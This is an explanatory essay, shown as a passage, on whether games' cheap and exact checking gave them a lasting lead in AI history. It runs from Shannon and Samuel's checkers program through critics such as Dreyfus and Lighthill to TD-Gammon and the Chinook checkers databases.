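# Games and perfect simulators in the history of AI: did cheap checking give a lasting lead?

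## What makes a game cheap to check, and what it means for a domain to lead

Games have been test problems for artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1950s, when researchers wrote the first programs for chess and checkers. Over the next six decades, programs matched or surpassed the best human players at checkers, backgammon, chess and Go, and learned to play dozens of video games for the Atari 2600 console. For much of that time, AI made slow progress on things most people find easier, such as holding a conversation or clearing a table. A common explanation is that games are cheap to check, because a program can play millions of times at almost no cost and the rules determine exactly how well it did after every game. If this explanation is right, domains with cheap checking ought to lead the others, and perhaps stay ahead. Testing this requires defining both cheap checking and what it means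 for a domain to lead.

### What a game gives a learning program

The rules of chess fit on a few pages and fully determine which moves are legal in any position, when the game is over and who has won. A programmer who codes them has a perfect simulator, a program that reproduces the whole task, so practice inside it is practice at the task itself. A flight simulator is not perfect in this sense, because a pilot who has mastered it still has something to learn in the air.

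The same rules score each game exactly, without judgement or noise, so two arbiters do not disagree about a checkmate. A new game starts instantly, a loss damages nothing, and a thousand games can run in parallel. Only the price of computing limits the number of attempts.

That freedom can matter a good deal. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used a neural network (a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers) to estimate which side was winning. According to undated course notes from the University of Alberta, when DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from only 160,000 games, it memorised how those games went and did poorly on others. To remedy this, DeepMind took one position from each of 30 million games that the program played against itself.

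Reinforcement learning is the usual way for a program to improve from its own attempts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2018) describes it as an agent learning by trial and error as it interacts with an environment. The feedback is a number called the reward, which in chess might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each game, the program adjusts its settings to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely, then plays again. The method needs many games because one number per game doesn't identify which of the program's forty moves were good. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program, so it improves as the program does and stays close to it in strength.

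A game can be easy to check and still hard to play well. According to the University of Alberta notes, a game of Go lasts about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10^360 possible lines of play. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. A program can't search every line, so it has to stop somewhere and guess how good the position is. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook whose preface dates from 2020, describes the classic design as a search function that looks ahead through possible moves and an evaluation function that scores how good a position is. A crude evaluation function for chess adds up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. The evaluation may be wrong, but it is available throughout the game, while the exact reward comes only at the end.

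The rules make only the result of a game easy to check. Proving that the twentieth move, for example, was the best one available can take as much searching as finding it did.

### Two statements of the idea from 2025

In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei named the link between checking and progress "verifier's law". His essay, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, begins with the observation that some tasks take far longer to solve than to check. Sudoku is the standard example. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, since the checker more or less repeats the sum. Other tasks take longer to check than to solve. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population. The gap also appears when language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of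 it) do the checking. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared how accurately such models solve problems and judge solutions. Judging had a larger advantage over solving on Sudoku, a type of logic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems than on tasks such as multiplying matrices, where a checker mostly repeats the work.

Wei's "verifier's law" makes two claims. The more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. (Wei writes "proportional", but he gives no units for either quantity, so the claim amounts to a ranking.) And AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task counts as verifiable to the degree that it has five properties:

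- objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is;
- fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- scalable to verify: many checks can run at the same time;
- low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution closely;
- continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem by how good they are.

Wei explains the law by how neural networks learn. A network learns through a long series of small adjustments, and a task with these properties allows many adjustments with a lot of information in each. He attributes AI's slower progress in the physical world to the same cause, because each attempt there takes longer.

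People can make a task easier to verify by doing the hard work once, in advance, so that every later check is quick. Wei's examples are the answer key to a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a piece of code. *RLVE* (2025) extends this idea with what it calls a verifiable environment, which has three parts: a template for the question, a program that generates new problems, and a verifier, here a program that scores each answer. For Sudoku, the verifier checks the filled grid against the constraints, so it needs no stored solution. Because the generator can keep producing new puzzles, a system can make unlimited attempts, as it can in a game.

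In *Verifiability*, a short essay that Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog on 16 November, Andrej Karpathy, one of the founders of OpenAI, names three conditions that determine how far an AI system can "practice" a task. The environment must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start, and efficient, so that many attempts are possible. It must also be rewardable, meaning that some automatic process can score each attempt. Karpathy writes that computers of the 1980s automated what people could specify step by step, whereas neural networks automate what people can verify. Chess shows the difference, since anyone can write down its rules but nobody can write down how to play it like a champion.

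The two lists partly overlap. Karpathy's "efficient" covers roughly what Wei divides into fast and scalable. Wei's list omits resetting, which matters a great deal when an attempt can break something. Karpathy does not require the reward to be a faithful measure of anything worthwhile. His examples of verifiable tasks include the amount of time people spend watching videos, which a computer can count without error even though more viewing may not be a good result.

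Wei and Karpathy wrote some 28 years after the chess program Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov and nine years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They already knew the results, so the games don't count as successful predictions of the law. This is one of several reasons to be cautious about it.

### Seven tasks against the five properties

Wei discusses the answer key, the test cases and the diet. The other ratings below apply his definitions to tasks he does not rate.

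| Task | Objective truth | Fast | Scalable | Low noise | Continuous reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for a game, no for a single move | No: win, draw or loss |
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for a game, no for a single move | Partly: margin in points |
| An Atari game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if points are the aim | Yes: points |
| Competition mathematics, with answer key | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly: bad reasoning can reach a right answer | No: right or wrong |
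| Code with tests | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly: tests miss errors | Partly: share of tests passed |
| A household chore | Partly | No | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| A diet recommendation | Partly | No: years | Hardly | No | Yes: blood pressure, for example |

Chess easily rates well on the first three criteria. Anyone who knows the rules agrees on the result, a computer recognises checkmate in a tiny fraction of a second, and games can run on separate processors without interfering with each other. Noise is harder to rate. The result shows exactly who won, but it is a poor measure of any particular move, because a blunder that the opponent overlooks can still earn the full reward. It takes many games to tell good moves from lucky ones. Chess rates poorly on continuous reward because a game has only three possible outcomes. Wei's remedy for pass-or-fail benchmarks, which is to average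 the results of many attempts, also works here. A win rate over a thousand games can give a fine-grained comparison of two versions of a program.

Two people in the same house may disagree about whether a robot has cleared the dinner table. As *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows for language tasks, when people differ over the right output, no fixed checker can be right every time, and a reward based on their judgements changes with the person judging. If seven people in ten call the table clear, a checker that always gives the same verdict on it will contradict at least three of the ten. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 verifiers for robots, explains most of the other entries in the row. Each physical attempt takes real time, and running attempts in parallel requires more robots, tables and dirty plates. The verifier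 usually has to infer success from imperfect sensors, and a camera may miss a glass behind a jug. Success comes in degrees (how much of the table, how safely, how neatly), so the task suits a continuous reward better than chess does, but those degrees are hard to measure. Resetting also takes work, since someone has to lay the table again and replace any broken glasses.

A simulated kitchen removes many of these difficulties. A program can read the final position of every plate and return an exact true or false. But unlike a chess program, the simulator is imperfect, and its verdict is only as reliable as its resemblance to a real kitchen. Wan and colleagues find that, across the methods they survey, the easier to obtain and more plentiful a verdict is, the less we can learn about the task from a high score.

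The ratings in the middle rows of the table depend on what is being tested. A long mathematical argument is harder to score than a game or a competition problem with a numerical answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) relied on human annotators to judge each step of solutions to open-ended problems. It also found that language models were generally better at judging the steps of their own solutions than at getting those steps right, so some of Wei's asymmetry remains without an answer key. Code with tests deserves a lower mark for noise than its reputation suggests. *Veritas* (2026) studied Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a program carries out by typing commands to a computer, and found that the official checkers accept wrong solutions more often than they reject correct ones. A system trained against such a checker can be rewarded for solutions that don't work.

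The property in the last column does little to separate the easy cases from the hard ones, since chess fails it and the diet passes. Wei concedes that most popular benchmarks fail it too. The other four properties do separate the games from the diet.

### Three ways to be ahead

A lead in capability is the most visible kind, and it is usually measured against the best humans. Plaat records that Deep Blue beat Kasparov in New York in 1997 and that AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016, when experts had expected play of that standard to be at least ten years away. Chess programs are not going to become worse than people again, so games can lose this lead only if systems for tasks that are hard to check catch up with the best humans at those tasks. The comparison is rough because no common scale covers both chess ratings and the quality of a legal brief, but we can compare whether,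 and in what year, a system passed the best people in each domain.

A domain leads in compute when the largest training runs go to it. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. The lead lasts only as long as the largest runs still consist of practice at games or other exactly scored tasks. A single run can combine such practice with other kinds of training. Developers typically begin by pretraining a language model to predict a large body of existing text, and may then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The size of the whole run and the share that goes to exactly scored practice are therefore different measures, and they can move in opposite directions.

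Low spending on a domain need not mean failure there. Eric Jang, who had set out to build a strong Go program from scratch, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026 that the open-source project KataGo had cut the computing needed to train one about fortyfold. Training Go programs became cheaper because people had learned how to do it. Heavy spending also need not result from easy checking. In an April 2026 comment that Willison reproduced, Karpathy gave two reasons for AI's rapid progress in programming. Tests provide a clear reward, and business customers pay well for the results, so developers put most of their staff on it.

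The third possibility is a lead in methods, where one domain supplies the techniques that others use. AlphaGo combined deep neural networks, reinforcement learning, self-play and a form of tree search, which chooses a move by examining possible continuations and working back from their values. Li lists the fields that AlphaGo's creators thought worth trying next, including robotics, scheduling, industrial control, protein folding and the search for new materials, but these were only hopes. The lead persists if people in such fields keep adopting techniques that game researchers worked out first, and get better results with them than without. It erodes if game researchers start borrowing techniques from other fields instead. Reputation is weaker evidence, because an example can remain the best one for teaching long after engineers have moved on to other tools. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric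 Jang* page, for instance, still presents AlphaGo as the "cleanest worked example" of search, learning from experience and self-play.

All three depend heavily on how broadly one defines the domain. Games are one group of tasks that are easy to check, and competition mathematics and code with tests are others, with the reservations above. If mathematics and code replace games as the area where AI is strongest, or where the computing goes, games will have lost their lead, but easily checked tasks as a whole will still be ahead.

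## 1950 to 1988: why AI research began with chess and checkers

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, described how a computer could play chess. He thought the program might have no practical importance, but he hoped it would help solve problems that did, such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody.

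Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. Its rules clearly define the legal moves and the goal. The game is hard enough to be interesting, but not too hard for a satisfactory solution. Most people believe that playing it well takes thinking, so a skilful program would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Chess also proceeds in separate steps, which suits a digital computer.

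The rules of chess attracted Shannon because they described the problem completely. His list does not include the ease of playing many practice games. His program would not learn, which he called its chief weakness, so playing a million games would not have improved it. He suggested that a second program could adjust the first according to the results of its games, but he considered the methods known at the time impractical.

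### Shannon's two strategies

In principle, a computer could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Shannon estimated that a player usually has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. He wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his figures imply about 10^106. Storing the right move for every position would also be infeasible, since there are about 10^43 positions.

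A practical program therefore needs an evaluation function. Shannon's added up the values of each side's pieces, subtracted half a pawn for each weak pawn, added a tenth of a pawn for each legal move, and compared the two totals. The weights for weak pawns and legal moves were his rough guesses, and he could not confirm them from the rules of chess.

He then described two ways to search. A type A program examines every line to a fixed depth. Even if it evaluated one position per microsecond, it would need more than 16 minutes per move to look three moves ahead for each side. It would also play badly, because it might stop halfway through an exchange of queens and score the position as if one side were a queen ahead. A type B program follows forcing moves, such as checks and captures, until the position is quiet, and ignores moves that look pointless.

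Shannon favoured type B, which is closer to how people play. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, type B was more popular with programmers until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient searching made type A programs stronger.

### Minimax and alpha-beta pruning

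Either kind of program needs a rule for turning the scores at the ends of many lines into a choice of move. The standard rule is minimax. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. The evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions from White's point of view:

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
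| B | −7, +8, +2 | −7 |
| C | +3, −6, +9 | −6 |

Minimax gives each of White's moves the lowest score that Black can force, then picks the move with the highest of these scores. White should therefore play A, which is worth +1. C could lead to +9, the highest score in the table, but Black would choose the reply worth −6. The three values in the last column come from an example of Shannon's, and the other scores are only for illustration. In a deeper search, the program repeats the same two steps at every level, starting from the last moves searched.

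Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move with less work. After the program examines A, it has established that White can get at least +1. Black's first reply to B scores −7. Black can choose that reply, so B can't be worth more than −7, and the program skips the other two replies. Under C, the first reply scores +3, so C could still be better than A, but the second scores −6 and rules C out. The program has evaluated six positions instead of nine, and the other three scores could not have changed its choice. The method is named after two limits that the program updates as it searches: alpha, the score that one player can already secure, and beta, the most that the opponent has to allow.

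The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with B, then C, then A, it would have evaluated all nine positions. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Arthur Samuel, who developed a checkers program at IBM, explained that with the best order, alpha-beta reduces the effective number of choices at each turn to about the square root of the actual number. With eight choices per turn, his computer could then look ten turns ahead in about five minutes, instead of more than 1,000 hours. Real savings were smaller, but still often a factor of a thousand or more. Even ideal pruning would only cut Shannon's 10^120 lines of chess to about 10^60, so a chess program would still need an evaluation function.

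### How Samuel's program learned

Samuel chose checkers because its rules are simpler than those of chess, which let him concentrate on learning. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he wrote that a game removes many of the complications of a real-life problem. He wanted an activity with a definite goal and known rules, and he noted that many economically important problems don't have such rules.

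His program looked a few turns ahead, scored the positions it reached and chose a move by minimax. The score was a weighted sum of several terms. One measured which side had more pieces, counting a king as one and a half ordinary men, and others measured features like freedom to move and control of the centre. Samuel then tried two ways of making the program improve.

The simpler one was rote learning. The program saved positions from its games along with the scores its search had given them. Suppose it normally looked three turns ahead. If a search ended at a saved position, the program could use the stored score, which already reflected three further turns, so it was in effect looking six turns ahead. It could then save that better score and build on it in later games. Samuel also had the program reduce a score slightly for each turn it lay in the future. Without this, a program with a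 winning position could make aimless moves indefinitely, since every path still led to a win eventually.

After storing about 53,000 positions, Samuel's checkers program played good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance. Its middle game had improved little, because positions there vary too much to repeat often. Samuel rated the program a "better-than-average novice" and estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many stored positions to improve its middle game.

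His other method, which he called learning by generalization, changed the weights in the evaluation function. Two versions of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Beta's weights stayed fixed throughout a game, while Alpha adjusted its weights after each move. Suppose Alpha had scored a position at +4, and a search from its next position gave +10. The first estimate had apparently been too low, which was a reason to give more weight to the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour and less to those that had counted against it. Alpha kept a running record of how well each term agreed with such corrections and set the weights accordingly. It used 16 terms at a time, and regularly replaced the least useful with one from a reserve list of 22.

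If Alpha won the game, Beta received its weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark, and after three of these the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to try to get it out of a dead end. Alpha won 16 of the first 28 games and lost 12. It played extremely poorly at the start, and by the end people described its play as better than average, but it still had not learned to win with two kings against one in a corner. Samuel nevertheless reported that a computer could learn in 8 to 10 hours of play to beat the person who had programmed it.

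Exact scoring contributed less to this early success of self-play than we might expect. Alpha changed its weights by comparing one of its own estimates with a later one, without waiting for the game's result. Some games had no exact result, because Samuel stopped unfinished games after 70 moves and had the program judge who was ahead. He anchored the learning instead by fixing the term for piece advantage himself. Without this fixed term, he pointed out, the program could make its estimates agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which never changes. If he had reversed the term's sign, the program would have learned give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

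Practice was also slow and expensive, since the program took up to about 30 seconds per move and computer time cost a lot. By 1967 Samuel had turned to what he called book learning, in which the program compared its preferred moves with those in records of checkers masters' games. It could process 300 to 600 recorded moves a minute, against roughly one a minute in actual play, so learning from human records was more efficient than self-play. He also replaced the weighted sum with tables that scored combinations of features, because a feature may be valuable only when another is present. On a scale where 1 means that the program always ranks the master's move first and 0 means no relationship, the tables reached 0.48 after about 174,000 moves, while the weighted sum levelled off at 0.26. People still had to supply the features, because Samuel had found no way for the program to generate its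 own.

### The win over Robert Nealey

Samuel's program became famous for beating Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. Accounts differ on the year of the game. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* page, which reprints the moves from a 1997 book by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer, gives 1962. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. Schaeffer found that Nealey had not played in the major national events and did not win the Connecticut title until 1966.

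Schaeffer checked the game with Chinook, his much stronger checkers program. The position was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, when he moved the last man guarding his back row and allowed Samuel's program to get a king. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake that gave Nealey a chance to draw, but he missed it and lost. Nealey himself believed the machine had played the ending perfectly.

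So the program could beat a competent player who made mistakes, a considerable achievement for a program that had learned some of its play, but it wasn't close to the best human players. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post, with one win and five draws. In 1965 the world champion, Walter Hellman, won all four of his postal games against the program, although Samuel reports that it drew one hurried game with him in person. Schaeffer records eight more losses in 1966, four each against Hellman and his challenger, Derek Oldbury.

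One game is poor evidence of a player's strength, but because of this one, many people believed for decades that computers had solved checkers. Researchers largely moved on to chess. When Schaeffer asked a Canadian funding official in 1992 why the agency had rejected his checkers project, the official replied, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

### A ten-year forecast and a fruit fly

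Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, expected much faster progress. Simon presented their forecast to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it, but this took 40 years. They also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important mathematical theorem within the same ten years. They expected computers to write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements.

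Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes at length the reasoning behind the forecast. Simon and Newell called a problem well-structured if people could state it in numbers and solve it by a known, practical method. Drafting a sick-leave policy and judging the quality of a school system were ill-structured problems. They believed that computers were beginning to solve ill-structured problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. Their evidence included a program that found proofs of theorems, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers" and several that played chess at a rudimentary level.

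But chess is ill-structured only because nobody has a practical method for computing the best move. Its goal is clear, unlike a school system's. A program that handles a huge search well may still have no way to decide what counts as a good school. Simon and Newell predicted success in both chess and music within ten years, so they evidently did not expect tasks with exact scoring to get far ahead. Simon never withdrew the forecast. In an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), he called it highly successful and said he would make the same predictions again.

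John McCarthy, another founder of the field, popularized the saying that chess is the fruit fly, or *Drosophila*, of AI. McCarthy (1989) credited it to the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod. In a later version of the same talk, McCarthy said Kronrod made the remark "probably in 1966", when Stanford University was playing a year-long computer chess match by telegraph against an institute in Moscow. Geneticists study fruit flies because they can keep thousands in bottles and breed a new generation in about two weeks, and what they learn applies to other animals. The historian Nathan Ensmenger, in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, likewise takes the comparison to mean that chess is a simple, familiar subject that can produce knowledge about more complex ones.

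The comparison rests on two claims. The first is that chess experiments are easy to run, which was only partly true in the 1960s. Physicists at Kronrod's institute resented the computer time used for games. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Alexander Kronrod*, when the Communist Party reprimanded him for signing a letter, the physicists used the reprimand as an excuse to remove him. The second claim is that the results will carry over beyond chess. The success of type A programs weakened this claim by showing that a computer could play strong chess without choosing what to think about the way a master does. In a 1997 article that the SWI-Prolog website reproduces, McCarthy complained that chess programmers had in effect been breeding flies for racing.

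Prestige also drew researchers to chess. The Computer History Museum argues that the founders of AI inherited a philosophical tradition that ranked logic and mathematics above bodily and social skills. That tradition may help explain why they worked on games, but it can't explain why their programs made more progress on games than on other problems.

### The blocks world

Researchers could also reproduce some tasks other than games completely inside a computer. In the late 1960s, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began to use the "blocks world", a table with a few coloured blocks and pyramids on it. Terry Winograd built the best-known program for it, SHRDLU, and described it in *Understanding Natural Language* (1972). A user typed questions and instructions in English, and SHRDLU answered the questions and followed the instructions by moving blocks with an arm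 in an entirely simulated scene.

SHRDLU could hold a sensible conversation about this table. When a user told it to find a block taller than the one it was holding and "put it into the box", SHRDLU worked out that "it" meant the taller block. It cleared away anything on top of a block before moving that block, and could later explain why. It did this by translating each sentence into a small program, which it ran against a complete list of the objects and their positions. The list also helped with ambiguous sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box, and SHRDLU could check the list to see which existed.

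The blocks world was a perfect simulator of its simulated table. It held every relevant fact without error, and a program could check at once whether a command had succeeded. But Winograd wrote SHRDLU's grammar and its knowledge of blocks by hand. The program did not improve through thousands of hours of practice, so we can't learn from its history how far easy practice would have taken it. It does show that a program built for a completely specified and exactly checkable task can be of little use elsewhere.

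Real scenes were harder because nobody supplies a list of the objects in them. In 1970 an MIT group connected a computer to a camera and a mechanical arm, and the system built a copy of a simple block structure from spare blocks. Vision programs of the period relied on how straight edges meet at the corners of flat-sided solids. In an ordinary room, shadows create false edges, real edges disappear where two surfaces have the same brightness, and a coat on a chair has hardly any straight edges.

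Programs built for conversation met a similar obstacle. Every noun on SHRDLU's table referred to something on a short list, but understanding a remark elsewhere can depend on almost anything people know. "The shop was closed, so we had toast" makes sense only to someone who knows what shops sell and what people keep at home. Adding words to SHRDLU's vocabulary would not have supplied that knowledge. Winograd came to think the limitation was fundamental. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that a program can operate only within the domain its designers have spelled out in advance.

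### Dreyfus, Lighthill and Moravec

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been making a related argument since *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation. He held that AI researchers had mistaken early successes on simple problems for first steps towards general intelligence. Experience, he argued, lets a chess player see a promising area of the board without checking possibilities one at a time. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he classed chess and Go as "complex-formal" activities, which have fixed rules but too many possibilities to search. He classed understanding language and recognizing objects as "nonformal", because what matters in them depends on the situation and nobody can write rules for it in advance.

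AI researchers reacted angrily. Seymour Papert of MIT replied with a paper, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Dreyfus had also scorned the standard of computer chess, and in 1967 he lost a game to MacHack, a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The defeat was embarrassing but had little bearing on his main argument. Chess was on the formal side of his division, and a program that won by calculation did not show that calculation would work for language or vision. His argument did have a gap, because it was directed at rules that people write down, and a system that learned from enough examples might not need them.

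James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, was similarly gloomy about AI in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, which Britain's Science Research Council published in 1973. He saw value in using computers for industrial automation and for studying the brain, but not in the work on general-purpose robots that was supposed to link the two. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of a problem that methods that work on a small example fail on a realistic one. He applied this criticism to games too. He put the best chess programs at the level of an experienced club amateur and attributed much of their success to the human knowledge in their evaluation functions.

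The council printed replies alongside the report, including one from Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh. Lighthill also debated Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory on television. McCarthy's 1974 review of the report objected that Lighthill had left out AI's actual subject, how problems can be solved in complex situations. McCarthy argued that this was worth studying apart from any use in factories or brain research. Anyone who had read Shannon's estimate for chess also already knew about the combinatorial explosion. But alpha-beta had only reduced it, and the critics were right that faster search alone wouldn't determine what a program should search for in a photograph or a conversation. British funding for AI fell sharply after the report.

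By the 1980s, computers were clearly better at games than at everyday skills. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. (The world champions at checkers and chess were still human.) He attributed this difference to evolution, which has been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for a tiny fraction of that time. People find seeing easy because so much of the brain is devoted to it. His account competes with the explanation that computers did better at games because the results were easy to check.

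Moravec still thought computers could eventually handle perception. He estimated that matching the human brain would take about ten trillion calculations per second and expected a personal computer to reach that speed by about 2030. Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, agreed that perception and movement were the hard part but doubted that faster computers would be enough. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that researchers should give up simplified worlds and build robots that respond directly to what their sensors detect, starting with machines about as capable as insects.

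## 1989 to 2007: backgammon, checkers and chess programs reach the top

Within a decade of Moravec's book, computers had matched the top backgammon players, overtaken the top checkers players and beaten the world chess champion. The rules of all three games give exact results, but the programmers used those results in different ways. The backgammon program TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. The team behind the checkers program Chinook worked backwards from finished games until no guesswork remained. Deep Blue used the rules of chess mainly to look ahead, and its builders relied on chess experts to judge the positions it reached.

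### TD-Gammon

Backgammon players move their pieces according to rolls of two dice. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Gerald Tesauro, who developed the TD-Gammon program at IBM, counts 21 different rolls with about 20 legal moves for each. That makes several hundred possibilities per turn, against 30 to 40 in chess, so a program can't search far ahead and needs a very good evaluation function to judge positions. Programmers had tried to write one with the help of experts, but expert judgement was hard to put into code, and the experts kept changing their minds about what was good.

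Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from records of expert games and reached a strong intermediate level. TD-Gammon learned by playing against itself. Its neural network received the number of pieces each side had at each place on the board, and estimated each side's chances of a normal win and of a "gammon", which counts double. The program scored the position after every legal move and chose the move that led to the best position for the side whose turn it was.

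After each move, the program adjusted the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) by a method called temporal-difference learning. For a single weight w and a single output Y, the rule is:

w(t+1) − w(t) = α × [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] × Σ λ^(t−k) × ∇Y(k), summed from k = 1 to k = t

Y(t) is the network's estimate at step t, and α is a small number that sets the size of the corrections. ∇Y(k) measures how much the estimate at step k would change if the weight changed slightly. λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the correction applies to earlier estimates.

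Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network puts White's chance of winning at 0.50 before a move and 0.58 after it. The later estimate reflects one more roll and one more move, so the method treats the difference of 0.08 as an error in the earlier one. Let α be 0.1, and take a weight for which ∇Y is 0.5. If λ is 0, the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.004, which moves the first estimate slightly towards 0.58. If λ is 0.7 and ∇Y was 0.4 one step earlier, the sum is 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.78, and the weight rises by 0.00624. When the game ends, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so if White wins from a position that the network rated at 0.90, the error is 0.10.

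Samuel's checkers program also learned by comparing its estimates, but he had to fix the value of a piece by hand to keep the estimates from drifting. In TD-Gammon, the exact result of each game prevented this drift by correcting the estimates for positions near the end. Over many games, these corrected estimates improved the estimates for earlier positions.

Training began with random weights, so both sides played at random and some games lasted thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the raw board position, with no human advice on strategy, played about as well as Neurogammon. Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-made features, and the result, TD-Gammon 1.0, was much stronger than any earlier program. Version 2.1 had played 1.5 million games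 against itself, according to the blog post *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*.

TD-Gammon then played some of the best players in the world. A normal win was worth one point, but gammons and agreed increases in the stakes could make a win worth more.

| Version | Opponents | Games | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (late 1991) | Bill Robertie, Paul Magriel and Malcolm Davis | 51 | Lost by 13 points |
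| 2.0 (1992) | Top players at the World Cup of Backgammon | 38 | Lost by 7 points |
| 2.1 | Bill Robertie | 40 | Lost by 1 point |

Forty games are too few to separate skill from lucky dice. In 1979 an earlier program, BKG, won a short match against the world champion, but Robertie, a former champion, later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against the best players. He estimated that TD-Gammon 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point of those players.

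Backgammon players had a better test, called a rollout, which could check a single decision statistically. To compare two moves, a computer plays out the position after each one thousands of times with different dice rolls, and the move with the better average result is probably the better move. A rollout usually took several hours of computing, and it could mislead if the program played badly.

For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving a piece to a valuable but exposed place. TD-Gammon's rollouts favoured moving one of the two rearmost pieces instead. Using TD-Gammon to evaluate its own choice of move is somewhat circular, but a few top players tried the new move in tournaments and did well. By 1995 the old move had almost disappeared. Kit Woolsey, then one of the world's best players, wrote that the program's "positional judgment is far better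 than mine", though people could still beat it in positions that required exact calculation.

Backgammon suited self-play unusually well. The dice produce varied positions, whereas in a game without chance, two copies of a program may repeat the same narrow range of play. Pieces mostly move forward, so even random games eventually end and produce a reward. Small changes in position also tend to cause small changes in the chance of winning, which makes the evaluation easier to learn. Tesauro expected chess and Go to be harder for these reasons. Chess and Go results are as exact as backgammon results, so exact scoring can't explain why self-play worked so well in backgammon first.

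### Chinook and the solution of checkers

Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta started the Chinook project in 1989 to challenge the world checkers champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley was probably the best player in the game's history and had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. In 1990 Chinook earned the right to play him for the title, and he narrowly won their match in 1992. He withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness and died eight months later. The university's *Project Milestones* page attributes Chinook's victory to "human frailty".

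Chinook defended the title in 1995, and by 1996 it was much stronger than any living player. But no further match could show whether it was better than Tinsley. Schaeffer's team could instead try to solve the game, which means working out the result when neither side makes a mistake. A program that used the solution would never lose.

The team built databases of endings by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from finished games. The computer first lists all 120 positions with a single piece on the board and records who has won. It then turns to the 6,972 positions with two pieces. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a win for the opponent. The computer goes through the list repeatedly until it finds no more wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. It can then start on three pieces,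 because any capture leads to a position it has already settled.

A database entry is exact, unlike the score from an evaluation function. The team finished the databases for up to eight pieces in 1996, after seven years of work. After a pause, they started again in 2001, and faster computers repeated this work in a month. By 2005 the databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer.

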